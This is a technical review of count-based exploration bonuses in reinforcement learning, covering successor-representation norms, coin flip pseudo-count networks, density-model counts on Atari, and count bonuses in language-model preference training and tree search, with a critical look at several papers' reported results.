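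The ends of episodes cause a separate problem. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (Yu, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) cuts off the target at the end of an episode, so the next state contributes nothing. A state that always comes just before the end settles at a norm of 1 instead of 20, so its bonus stays twenty times that of an equally familiar state far from any ending, however often the agent returns. E-values have the opposite bias, because they treat whatever follows the end as fully known. In a task where a car must escape a valley, Choshen and colleagues found that states near the goal had generalised counts that were too high for the number of times they had been visited.

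Removing the cut-off has a drawback too, because a constant positive bonus gives the agent a reason to delay the end of an episode. Machado and colleagues argue that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged in the long run because it converges to the same constant everywhere, but that is true only of tasks that never end. In the four-by-four grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, any $\beta$ above 1.11 would make wandering forever worth more than walking to the top-right corner.

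### RiverSwim and SixArms

Machado and colleagues tested the bonus on two small problems in which an agent can easily settle for low rewards. RiverSwim has six positions along a river. As *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes it, swimming downstream always works, but swimming upstream succeeds only 30% of the time. The lowest position gives a reward of 5 per step and the highest gives 10,000. SixArms has a central state and six states with rewards. The best of these gives 6,000 per step but is hard to reach.

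Sarsa, a basic temporal-difference algorithm, earned 24,770 on RiverSwim in 5,000 steps when it explored only through random actions, about what an agent would earn by collecting 5 at every step. Adding the norm bonus raised the average over 100 runs to 1.21 million. With the tuned settings, $\beta = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the first visit to a state with an unknown successor earned a bonus of 10,000, equal to the largest real reward.

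| Method | RiverSwim (millions) | SixArms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Sarsa with norm bonus | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Planning with substochastic norm | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| R-MAX | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.09 | 9.49 |

The last three methods learn a model of the task and plan with it. R-MAX treats rarely tried actions as if they gave the maximum reward. The MBIE-EB scores come from *The many faces of optimism*. The planner with the substochastic norm does well, but it keeps exact counts to build $\tilde P$, so its score doesn't show that a norm can replace them. Sarsa with the norm bonus does test this, because it keeps no counts. It received far less reward than MBIE-EB, although planning may explain some of the gap.

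As a control, Yu and colleagues gave Sarsa the true successor representation from the start. Every norm is then 20, so the bonus is the same in every state and contains no information about visits. On RiverSwim, the score fell from 1.20 million to 0.33 million, which suggests that the changing norm mattered there. On SixArms, it fell only from 1.03 million to 0.97 million. Plain Sarsa, with the same step size and rate of random actions, earned 0.38 million on SixArms, and a constant bonus of 0.05 per step can hardly explain the difference. The difference probably came from a few lucky runs that found the best arm, so the SixArms averages are weak evidence about counting.

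Yu and colleagues also tried the norm bonus in four grid worlds with no reward. In three of them, the agent had reached less than half of the cells after 8,000 steps. Part of the problem was how the agent used the bonus. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* that if action values start at zero, a positive bonus makes the first action tried look better than the untried ones, so a greedy agent repeats it. Starting the values at 20 improved coverage, but the agent still explored much more slowly than one using Yu and colleagues' own bonus, which penalises moves into states that are easy to reach from many others. That bonus stays informative even when the whole successor representation is known, so it measures the layout of the environment more than the number of visits.

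### A count that includes the reward

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a variant called the default representation. It replaces the discount factor with $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward for the current step, rescaled to be at most zero, and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $Z$ for the representation, the update target is

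$$e^{r/\lambda}\left(\mathbb{1}\{s=j\} + Z(s',j)\right)$$

A route through states with lower rewards therefore counts for less than an equally long route through states with higher rewards. If all rewards are equal, $Z$ is the successor representation multiplied by a constant.

Their bonus for a state-action pair is $\beta\log\|Z(s,a)\|_2$. With it, Sarsa scored 2.96 ± 0.25 million on RiverSwim (95% confidence interval), compared with 1.21 ± 0.57 million for the successor representation. On SixArms, it scored 3.52 ± 4.57 million, compared with 1.07 ± 2.71 million. The two SixArms intervals overlap and extend below zero, although scores can't be negative in a task without negative rewards.

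The SixArms intervals are probably mislabelled. No run can earn more than 30 million, so with an average of 3.52 million, the standard deviation across runs can be at most 9.7 million. But the formula Tse and colleagues give for their intervals would require a standard deviation of 23 million. If the printed figures instead describe the spread of individual runs, the averages are much more precise and the default representation is clearly ahead.

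Even so, a higher score doesn't make this norm a better count. On RiverSwim, rewards are rescaled linearly so that 0 becomes −1 and 10,000 becomes 0. With $\lambda = 1$, as Tse and colleagues used there, the factor $e^{r/\lambda}$ is 0.37 for an original reward of 0 and 1 for an original reward of 10,000. If $Z$ starts as the identity matrix, as it usually does in their work, a state-action pair that gives no original reward and leads back to itself starts with a norm of 1, which falls to 0.58 with repeated visits. With $\beta = 100$, its bonus falls from 0 to −54. Pairs with an original reward of 10,000 keep a higher norm. The bonus therefore steers the agent away from familiar places with low rewards, which is useful on RiverSwim but mixes the count with the reward. If $Z$ started at zero, as the successor representation does, the same bonus would rise with every visit.

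### From tables to screens

For Atari games, Machado and colleagues replaced states with features. A network turns the screen into a vector $\phi(s)$, and a separate branch predicts the successor features, the expected discounted sum of future feature values:

$$\psi(s) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(S_1)] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(S_2)] + \dots$$

where $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are the states that follow $s$.

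The features are never negative, and the network scales them to add up to 1, so each step adds its full discount to the norm of $\psi$, as in the table. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the norm should approach 100. The bonus is $0.05/\|\psi(s)\|$.

If the network learns the features $\phi$ and the successor features $\psi$ together, it can make $\psi$ trivial to predict by setting $\phi$ to zero or making it identical for every screen. Machado and colleagues therefore stop the gradient of the successor-feature loss before it reaches $\phi$. To train $\phi$ before the agent finds any reward, they add an auxiliary task in which the network predicts the next screen from the current screen and the action.

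The table compares average scores on six hard-exploration games after 100 million frames. The "no bonus" agent uses the same basic network and the same mixed Monte Carlo update, which blends in the actual return of each episode, but has neither the bonus nor the auxiliary task.

| Game | DQN | No bonus | Successor features | Context-tree model | PixelCNN | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.4 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 | 29.4 | – |
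| Gravitar | 119 | 1,078 | 457 | 200 | 275 | 790 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 1,395 | 2,942 | 1,672 | 525 |
| Private Eye | 1,447 | 113 | 104 | 33 | 14,386 | 61 |
| Solaris | 783 | 2,245 | 1,890 | 1,147 | 2,279 | 1,270 |
| Venture | 4 | 1,220 | 1,349 | 0 | 856 | 954 |

Machado and colleagues point out that their agent beat the context-tree agent on five of the six games and RND on four of five. The agent without a bonus has the same record against both, so these wins are not evidence that the bonus helps. Compared with that agent, the full method scored far higher on *Montezuma's Revenge*, slightly higher on *Venture* and less than half as much on *Gravitar*. They had chosen $\beta$ by trying values on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and scores in the ten runs on that game ranged from 400 to 2,500.

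On *Montezuma's Revenge*, removing the auxiliary task lowered the average score from 1,395 to 100 over four runs, with a highest score of 400. Keeping the auxiliary task but removing the bonus lowered the average to 398.5, also over four runs. The bonus therefore seems to need good features, and good features alone achieve more than the bonus alone. Yu and colleagues cite 398.5 as the score without the auxiliary task, which makes their own method's 551.5 without that task look like a smaller improvement than it was.

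Replacing the $\ell_1$ norm with the $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) norm gave similar scores on most games and 1,779 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The $\ell_2$ norm approaches different limits for different states. In the tabular case with $\gamma = 0.95$ and unlimited visits, it approaches 20 for a state that loops to itself and 14.1 for a state that alternates with another. Good scores evidently don't require equal bonuses for equally familiar states.

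### Would an unseen screen look familiar?

In a table, an unvisited state keeps its initial norm of zero, but in a network every update can change the prediction for every screen. The problem is worse here because the norm that the network has to learn is the same for all states. In the extreme case, the network outputs the same norm for every screen. That norm then grows as it does for the self-looping state, except that every step counts as a visit. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it would reach 19.9 after a thousand steps in one room, and a room that the agent had never entered would have the same norm and so look just as familiar.

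Rashid and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a one-dimensional regression task. They set ten networks to output about 3 everywhere, then trained them on a few points. Training also changed the outputs away from those points, differently in each network. With successor features, only the initial value marks a screen as new, so losing it would do the same harm as a density model's false count for an unvisited state. To fix the problem, Rashid and colleagues add a term based on a separate visit count to the network's action values, but this doesn't help when the network's output is supposed to be the count.

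A real network is unlikely to give the same output for every screen, because it has to predict each successor feature separately and these differ between screens. The improvement from 398.5 to 1,395 on *Montezuma's Revenge* also suggests that the bonus varied usefully, since a uniform bonus would give the agent no direction. But training never penalises the network for predicting a total near 100 on an unseen screen, and Machado and colleagues compared norms with real visit counts only in RiverSwim's six states. Random network distillation is less prone to this failure because a constant output cannot fit its target, which differs from state to state.

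## Can a network be trained to output the count directly?

A network can learn to output a count if its training labels are random. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) train a "coin flip network" to predict a fresh set of coin flips, each +1 or −1, every time the agent visits a state. Because the flips are unpredictable, the network's best prediction is the average of all the flips that came with that state. This average tends to be far from zero after a few flips and close to zero after many, so its size indicates how often the agent has visited the state.

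### Averaging the flips

Each visit comes with a label, a vector of $d$ entries that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose $d$ is 4 and the agent visits a state three times, with labels (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1). The network trains to minimise the squared distance between its output and the labels, which is smallest when the output is their mean, (1/3, 1/3, −1, 1/3). The squares of these entries are 1/9, 1/9, 1 and 1/9, and their average is 1/3, which is one over the count.

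The method relies on the same arithmetic as the error of an average reward. A coin flip has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of $n$ independent flips has mean 0 and variance $1/n$. When the mean is zero, the variance is just the expected square. Writing $f(s)$ for the output of a fully trained network, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\|f(s)\|^2\right] = \frac{1}{N(s)}$$

The square root of the quantity in brackets is approximately $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, which is the exploration bonus before multiplying by $\beta$.

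The agent has to store each label with its state. If it drew a new label every time the network trained on a state, the average would shrink towards zero, and a state visited once would look like one visited thousands of times. Lobel and colleagues therefore keep the state-label pairs in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, and train on random batches from it.

This approach removes the three restrictions on density models, which must output normalised probabilities, be learning-positive and train exactly once per visit. The count comes from the labels, not from the size of an update, so training twice on the same pair does no harm. The network can have any architecture and can train on shuffled batches for any number of steps.

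### How precise is the estimate?

The example gave the exact count partly by luck. After three visits, an entry of the mean is ±1 if all three flips agree, which has probability 1/4, and ±1/3 otherwise. The flips agreed in exactly one of the example's four entries. If they had agreed in none, which happens 32% of the time, the average square would have been 1/9 and the pseudo-count 9 instead of 3.

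More coins reduce this error. Lobel and colleagues show that the square of one entry has variance $2/n^2 - 2/n^3$ after $n$ visits, and averaging over $d$ independent entries divides the variance by $d$. Taking the square root and dividing by the true value $1/n$ gives the relative standard deviation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

The estimate's relative error is zero after one visit, because the square of ±1 is always 1. With the 20 coins that Lobel and colleagues used in all their experiments, it rises to 22% after two visits and 31% after 100, and it keeps rising with more visits but never exceeds 32%. The bonus is the square root of the estimate, so its relative error is about half as large, or 16%. Reducing the estimate's error to 10% would take about 200 coins.

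Any labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the right answer on average, but coin flips give the estimate with the smallest variance. With 20 labels drawn from a normal distribution, the relative error after a single visit would be 32%, compared with zero for coin flips. The difference almost disappears by 100 visits, so using coin flips matters most for new states, where the bonus is largest.

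Old labels stay in the average, so an error in a state's count also lasts. If the flips from its first hundred visits cancel unusually well, the state will look too familiar until many more visits dilute them. An exploring agent can tolerate this because it will still visit the state occasionally, but a cautious agent that compares many actions will tend to choose those whose penalties are too small.

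### Which states share a count?

If a camera never produces the same image twice, every image has only one label. A large enough network could memorise all the labels, and each image would then have a count of 1. At the other extreme, a network that cannot distinguish any two images outputs the average of all the labels, and every image's count is the total number of steps. A useful pseudo-count lies between these extremes. Where it lies depends on the network's architecture and how long it trains, so the choice of training still matters even without the restrictions on it.

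For a linear network, Lobel and colleagues derive exactly how states share counts. If each state is a column of features $s$, and $S$ is a matrix with one row per past visit, the expected inverse count is

$$s^\top (S^\top S)^{-1} s$$

If every state has its own feature, this gives the ordinary table of counts. Suppose instead that states share features, and the agent has visited (1, 0) and (0, 1) 50 times each. Then $S^\top S$ has 50 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, and each of these states has a count of 50. The state (1, 1) has an inverse count of 1/50 + 1/50, so its count is 25, even though the agent has never visited it. Density models that treat features as independent make the same kind of error on new combinations.

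### When a new state produces an output near zero

A state with an entirely new feature gets an even worse estimate. If the example had a third feature that was zero on every visit, the data would contain no information about that feature's weight, and the solution with the smallest weights would set it to zero. The network's output for (0, 0, 1) would then be zero, which means an infinite count. Lobel and colleagues observe that neural networks also often output values close to zero for states very different from the training data, so the newest states get the highest estimated counts.

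They correct this with a random prior, which is a second network with random weights that never change. The coin flip network's output becomes the sum of a trainable part and this frozen part:

$$f(s) = \hat f(s) + f_{\text{prior}}(s)$$

The prior is scaled so that each of its outputs has an average square of 1 over the visited states. If the trainable part outputs roughly zero for a new state, the prior typically gives that state a pseudo-count near 1. For states in the buffer, the trainable part learns to cancel the prior and replace it with the average label. A new state's pseudo-count can still be too high if the trainable part also cancels the prior there, or if the prior's output there is unusually small.

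New states also need enough training. Once the buffer holds a million states, a given record appears in a random batch of 1,024 only about once in a thousand updates. Lobel and colleagues therefore sample records with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\text{updates}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\,\|f(s)\|^2$$

where $n_{\text{updates}}$ is the number of times the network has trained on the record. A record that the network has used once, with an estimated count of 1, has a priority of 1. A record that it has used a thousand times, with an estimated count of 100, has a priority of 0.0055, so the new record is about 180 times as likely to enter the next batch. All copies of the same state end up with nearly the same priority, so this does not bias the average of their labels.

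The two corrections work best together. With neither, the bonuses were accurate for states with more than five visits but wrong for newer ones. Prioritised sampling alone can fail to correct the error for a new state, because an output near zero also gives the state a low priority.

Lobel and colleagues also replaced every label with zeros to check whether the prior alone could explain their results. The trainable part then only has to cancel a frozen random network, which makes this version essentially random network distillation (RND). States visited more than once received almost no bonus. States visited once received either a high or a low bonus, probably depending on whether the network had already trained on them. The gradual fall in the bonus as visits increase therefore comes from the coin flips.

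A novelty penalty needs the prior, because an output near zero means almost no penalty. Prioritised sampling does not help with untried actions, because an action missing from the dataset never enters the buffer. Even when the prior works as intended, it gives an untried action a count of about 1, so that action gets the same penalty as one that occurs once in the data. Lobel and colleagues designed their network for exploration, and it takes only the state as input, so a penalty on untried actions would require adding the action as an input.

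### Tests against true counts

To test whether the outputs match real counts, Lobel and colleagues used a 42-by-42 grid that the agent sees as an 84-by-84-pixel image. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has 150 steps to reach a reward in the top-right. They recorded the true count $N$ of every cell and, after 100,000 steps, compared $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the bonuses from PixelCNN, RND and their own network.

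The coin flip network's bonuses closely followed the true ones. PixelCNN gave about the same bonus to states with one visit as to states with 25, although the correct bonuses are 1 and 0.2. Its bonuses were also on the wrong scale. RND ordered the states better than PixelCNN, but its bonuses varied widely between states with equal counts and fell faster than $1/\sqrt N$ for frequently visited states.

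An agent's behaviour affects which states it visits, so in a second test Lobel and colleagues removed this influence by having every method observe random actions. The task was Taxi, in which a driver picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination, again shown as images. In 200,000 steps, the random driver reached about 900 different states on a 5-by-5 map and 6,500 on a 10-by-10 map, an average of about 220 and 31 visits per state, respectively. The coin flip network was again the most accurate.

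Lobel and colleagues show these comparisons as scatter plots and don't give an overall error figure for any method. They do track the mean squared error of the bonus, averaged over ten runs, for versions of their own network in the grid. The version with both the prior and prioritised sampling had the lowest error.

These tests are easier than the problem pseudo-counts are meant to solve. In the grid, each state always produces the same image, so a table with one row per image would have given perfect counts. The results show that a network can recover counts from repeated images, but they don't show that it shares counts sensibly between images that are similar but not identical. They also cover only states the agent had visited, so they provide no evidence about the size of a penalty on an unseen state.

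Even an exact count does not measure how noisy the rewards are, as in the two corners of the four-by-four grid. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* tests exact counts on five levers with the same average reward but different noise, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Using inverse counts to choose which rewards to learn from gave more accurate estimates than using prediction errors. A measure that also accounted for noise and for the distance between estimate and target did better still. The paper adds that pseudo-counts do not account for the task, so they can mislead an agent when the environment changes. For example, if a familiar lever's rewards changed, its count would still be high.

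### Control tasks

Lobel and colleagues then tested the bonus on simulated robots that receive a reward only for completing a task. They added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and compared the combination with SAC alone and SAC with RND. They left out PixelCNN because the inputs are not images.

In one group of tasks, a robot arm pushes, slides or lifts an object to a target, with three levels of difficulty for each action. Both bonuses beat plain SAC on all nine tasks, and the coin flip network beat RND on six and tied on one. The other group had one task for a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze and four for a robot hand, such as opening a door and using a hammer. The coin flip network beat SAC on all five and RND on four. Its lead over RND was largest in the maze and in a task where the hand moves a ball, the two tasks where plain SAC never received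 a reward.

These results favour the coin flip network, though more accurate counts did not always bring more reward. In the deterministic grid, the agent with coin flips had much more accurate bonuses than the one with RND but performed about as well. It gained a clear advantage only when the researchers made actions less reliable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents with coin flips, PixelCNN and RND performed similarly.

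For that game, the coin flip network used a buffer of 20 million states, and Lobel and colleagues reserved 160 gigabytes of memory for it instead of the usual 16. A smaller buffer often drops old records of familiar states, and those states can then look new again. Still, the network performed only somewhat worse with a buffer of 5 million. Offline learning avoids losing records if the whole dataset stays available for training.

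### Counting responses in preference training

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Long texts almost never repeat word for word, but texts with similar content often have similar hidden states, which are vectors the model computes at every token. A coin flip network can take these vectors as input, so it needs only a few layers of its own.

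*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* counts whole pairs of prompts and responses. Its method, COPO, takes the last hidden state of the pair from a language model whose weights stay fixed while the counter trains. A small network reduces these 4,096 numbers to 32 and then to 20 coin-flip outputs. COPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. It adds a bonus for responses with low counts:

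$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response from the model being trained, the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. In each of three training rounds, the current model writes new responses to another portion of 60,000 prompts, and a small reward model picks the best and worst response to each prompt.

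The table compares COPO with DPO run over the same three rounds. The scores are win rates (%) against a reference model, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

| Round | Zephyr-7B, DPO | Zephyr-7B, COPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 27.2 | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 |

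COPO also outscored SELM, another exploration method, which reached 24.3 and 34.7 after three rounds. With a fifth of the prompts, Llama-3 scored 31.8 with COPO, 29.3 with SELM and 28.2 with DPO.

The paper credits the gains to more varied responses in the training data, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. COPO's lead over DPO was largest in the first round for both models, when the new responses came from the starting model and the bonus had not yet affected it. The bonus may have helped by changing the training objective directly. Another possible cause is that COPO trained a small set of added weights, whereas the baselines updated the whole model.

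The count can also reward the wrong kind of novelty. In the third round, the average length of Zephyr's responses grew from 1,655 to 1,739, and its length-corrected score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the counter scored longer responses as novel. The hash that included enemy positions in *Montezuma's Revenge* had a similar fault.

### Counting steps of reasoning

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) count at every token instead of once per response. To do this, they attach a small coin flip network to the final hidden layer of a second copy of the language model. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train the counter on responses from the starting model, so that ordinary text does not look new at first.

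To combine the counts for individual tokens into one bonus for the whole answer, Zhang and colleagues treat each inverse count as the variance of a reward estimate, add the variances and take the square root. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with a count of 100. The variances add up to 1, so the bonus is 1, whereas adding the 100 individual bonuses of 0.1 would give 10. The smaller figure is right if the errors at different tokens are independent, but independence is doubtful when two states differ by only one token. The final formula also divides the sum of the variances by the length of the answer before taking the square root, which reduces the bonus to 0.1 here and removes much of the incentive to write longer answers.

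Zhang and colleagues add the bonus to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only answers with an above-average bonus benefit from it. A cap lets the bonus increase the reinforcement of a good answer by at most half and cancel at most half of the penalty for a bad one, so a wrong answer is never reinforced just for being unusual.

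Adding the bonus to GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B across six sets of mathematics problems from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding it to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised accuracy from 42.2% to 44.9%. In a second task, Llama-3.1-8B wrote SQL database queries. On a test set outside its training data, the bonus raised its score from 74.7% to 78.0% with GRPO and from 76.8% to 77.3% with DAPO.

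These gains depended on filtering the bonuses. Zhang and colleagues keep only the 30% of tokens with the largest bonuses in each mathematical answer, discard isolated tokens and remove bonuses for irrelevant content, such as program code, which was counted as novel even though the model could not run it. Without the filter for irrelevant content, average accuracy fell from 42.2% to 38.9%, below GRPO with no bonus. The rule for combining the counts mattered much less, since adding standard deviations instead of variances lowered accuracy only to 41.9%.

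### Counting branches in tree search

Monte Carlo tree search solves a problem by growing a tree of partial solutions. At each fork, it usually takes the branch with the largest value of

$$Q_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_a}}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average result from branch $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has taken it, $N$ is the number of visits to the fork, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration.

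In a tree of text, two branches can express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* gives an example from a mathematics problem in which the search has already tried one algebraic substitution eight times. One new branch makes the same substitution in different words, and another uses a different method. Each new branch has one visit, so ordinary search gives them equal exploration bonuses.

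The paper proves how much reward this can lose in a simplified setting. Suppose every inferior strategy appears in $m$ equivalent wordings and the best strategy in only one. Over a long run, an algorithm that counts each wording separately loses $m$ times as much reward as one that keeps a single count for all wordings of a strategy. With one inferior strategy that earns 0.1 less than the best and has four wordings, the loss after $T$ choices is about $80\log T$ with separate counts and $20\log T$ with shared ones. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows exactly which wordings are equivalent.

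LPC-MCTS estimates counts from the hidden states of the model doing the reasoning, using a single linear layer with 20 coin-flip outputs. It scores every token in a branch, averages the highest 30% of scores after dropping isolated ones, and takes the reciprocal of this average as the branch's count. It needs no second copy of the model and adds at most 20% to training time. However, the hidden states change as the model learns, so old visits may no longer match the current features, much as visits stay recorded under the old code when a learned hash code changes.

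Different wordings of the same line of reasoning do share counts, but only weakly. After 16 updates on one branch, the counts of other branches with the same line of reasoning rose by 5.5%, while those of branches with a different one fell by 3.2%. If the wordings shared a count perfectly, 16 visits to one would add 16 to the count of every other. The theorem's factor of $m$ is therefore a poor guide to how much these learned counts help.

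The experiments covered mathematics with a code-execution tool and question answering with a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for different combinations of counts in training and testing.

| Counts in training | Counts in testing | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Questions, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Visits | 27.8 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 43.5 |
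| Learned | Visits | 29.0 | 63.8 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| Learned | Learned | 32.8 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 45.2 |

Learned counts helped in every case, and the gains were larger in mathematics. The paper suggests this is because mathematical problems offered more routes to choose from, averaging about four distinct first branches compared with fewer than two in question answering. The trained models also did better than models trained with two other novelty bonuses, one from Zhang and colleagues and one based on RND, when all were tested with ordinary tree search.

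In mathematics, using learned counts during testing accounted for 3.8 of the 5.0 points gained by Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 of the 4.4 gained by Qwen3-4B. But the coin flip layer does not train during testing, so a branch's count stays the same however often the search returns to it. Sharing visits between equivalent branches of the same tree therefore cannot explain this part of the gain. More likely, the frozen layer gives the search a fixed bias toward reasoning that was rare in training, and this bias happens to help on these problems.

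## Did count bonuses improve exploration, and was the count the reason?

Most of the evidence that pseudo-counts help an agent explore comes from Atari game scores. An agent can score higher because the bonus led it to new places, because it learned more from places it would have reached anyway, or because the researchers tuned its settings on that game.

### Fifteen rooms instead of two

Bellemare and colleagues trained their agent five times on each of five Atari games, chosen from 60 because occasional random actions explore them poorly. The bonus helped most in *Venture* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms, and to leave the first one, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door.

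The researchers tracked the agent's progress by reading the room number from the console's memory, which the agent could not see. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the agent without it had visited two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames.

The number of rooms an agent visits is better evidence about exploration than its score, because it goes up as soon as the agent enters a new room, even if the agent never learns to return. For example, when Bellemare and colleagues removed the mixed Monte Carlo update from the learning algorithm, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without it, but its value estimates soon became unreliable and its performance quickly got worse.

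They also added the bonus to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from fresh experience and then discards it. They counted a game as a failure if the final score was less than 50% better than random play. With the bonus, failures fell from 15 of the 60 games to 10.

The individual scores are more mixed. The bonus raised the average on *Kangaroo* from 47 to 5,476 and on *Enduro* from 0 to 749, although Bellemare and colleagues class both games as easy to explore. On *H.E.R.O.*, which they class as hard, it cut the average from 32,613 to 15,077. Plain A3C had the best score on 26 games, A3C with the bonus on 24 and DQN on 8. So the bonus helped some runs that had got stuck, but it did not improve A3C's performance overall.

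Whether losing a life ended the episode, a training choice unrelated to counting, also made a large difference. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, A3C with the bonus averaged 142 points when it did and 1,127 when it did not.

### Does a better density model explore better?

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the quality of the density model matters. They compared two DQN agents, one using counts from the context-tree model (CTS) and the other using counts from PixelCNN. The PixelCNN agent reached the higher maximum score in 52 of 57 games, and in 51 it had the larger area under the learning curve, which also reflects how quickly an agent learns.

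*Montezuma's Revenge* was an exception, where CTS scored higher than PixelCNN, 3,706 to 2,514. PixelCNN scored much higher on two other games with sparse rewards, with 15,807 against 8,359 on *Private Eye* and 1,356 against 82 on *Venture*. These are averages over only three runs, so the reversal on *Montezuma's Revenge* could be due to chance.

PixelCNN can learn more complicated patterns than CTS, and it also shares what it learns across the screen. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ostrovski and colleagues built a version of CTS that shares one set of parameters between all positions. On easier games such as *Q\*bert*, this version hurt performance about as little as PixelCNN did. On *Gravitar*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, it was no better than ordinary CTS, so sharing alone doesn't explain why PixelCNN did better on those games.

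The 52 wins are not all evidence of better exploration. PixelCNN's prediction gains vary less from one frame to the next and have clearer peaks at rare events. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that this makes its bonus less disruptive in games that need little exploration. In those games, the PixelCNN agent could beat the CTS agent just because its bonus is less disruptive.

### The mixed Monte Carlo update

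Both DQN agents with a bonus used the mixed Monte Carlo update, but the plain DQN baseline did not. Comparing them with the baseline therefore tests the combined effect of the bonus and the update.

Ordinary DQN learns from one step at a time. It compares its current estimate with the next reward plus its own estimate of what follows, which gives the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

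A Monte Carlo update instead compares the estimate with the discounted rewards that the agent actually received until the end of the episode:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{MC}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t - Q(s,a)$$

The mixed update combines the two errors with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[(1-w)\,\delta + w\,\delta_{\mathrm{MC}}\right]$$

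Suppose all values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an agent takes ten steps down a corridor and earns a bonus of 1 on the last. One pass of the one-step update over these steps, from first to last, changes only the value of the tenth action. Each further pass carries the value back one more step, while the bonus for the same spot keeps shrinking. With $w = 0.5$, the mixed target for the first action is $0.5 \times 0.99^9 \approx 0.46$ on the first pass. This target is noisier, because the actual return depends on every later action in the episode, including random ones, and it can stop the agent from converging on the best policy.

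Ostrovski and colleagues tested DQN with the PixelCNN bonus, with the mixed update, with both, and with neither. In *Bank Heist* and *Time Pilot*, the update alone accounted for most or all of the improvement. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*, the update lowered the score and accounted for most of the difference. In *H.E.R.O.*, the update and the bonus each helped, and their gains added up.

In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither the mixed update nor the bonus gave any significant benefit alone, but together they produced rapid progress. This is the paper's best evidence that the bonus matters, because it isolates the effect of adding the bonus to an agent that already has the update. The result may not hold for every implementation, since an agent that Machado and colleagues later trained with the mixed update and no bonus scored 1,220 on *Venture*.

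The same bonus was also less useful with another algorithm. Ostrovski and colleagues added it to Reactor, an agent that learns from several steps at a time but gives less weight to past actions that its current policy would be unlikely to take. The bonus improved Reactor's performance on a large share of the 57 games, but Reactor could not make full use of it in the hardest ones. The researchers suspect that this weighting is the reason, since an exploring agent has to learn from rare events that its policy does not yet make likely.

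### A bonus that failed to fade

PixelCNN's bonus never fades completely, so familiar changes of scene in *Montezuma's Revenge* acted as milestones for the agent. For example, it kept returning to the right-hand side of one room, although there was no reward there.

If a doorway takes up a fixed share of the agent's steps, an exact count would cut the doorway's bonus by a factor of 100 between the hundredth step and the millionth. If PixelCNN's prediction gain for the doorway levels off, the bonus falls only by a factor of 10. This error in the count may help a slow learner, because the bonus for reaching the doorway lasts long enough for the agent to learn the route and then explore beyond it.

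A correct bonus can instead fade too soon. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that in its alarm task, the inverse-square-root bonus averages zero per step over an infinite run, whatever the agent does. The bonus can therefore influence the agent only for a limited time, and an agent that learns too slowly will not respond to it in time.

Ostrovski and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, ignoring the game's own rewards, and these agents still reached high scores in some games with sparse rewards. The bonus must therefore have led them to places with points. This is partly because the games tend to reward players for reaching new places, so the result would be different in a game that put its points in a familiar room.

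### One agent, several bonuses

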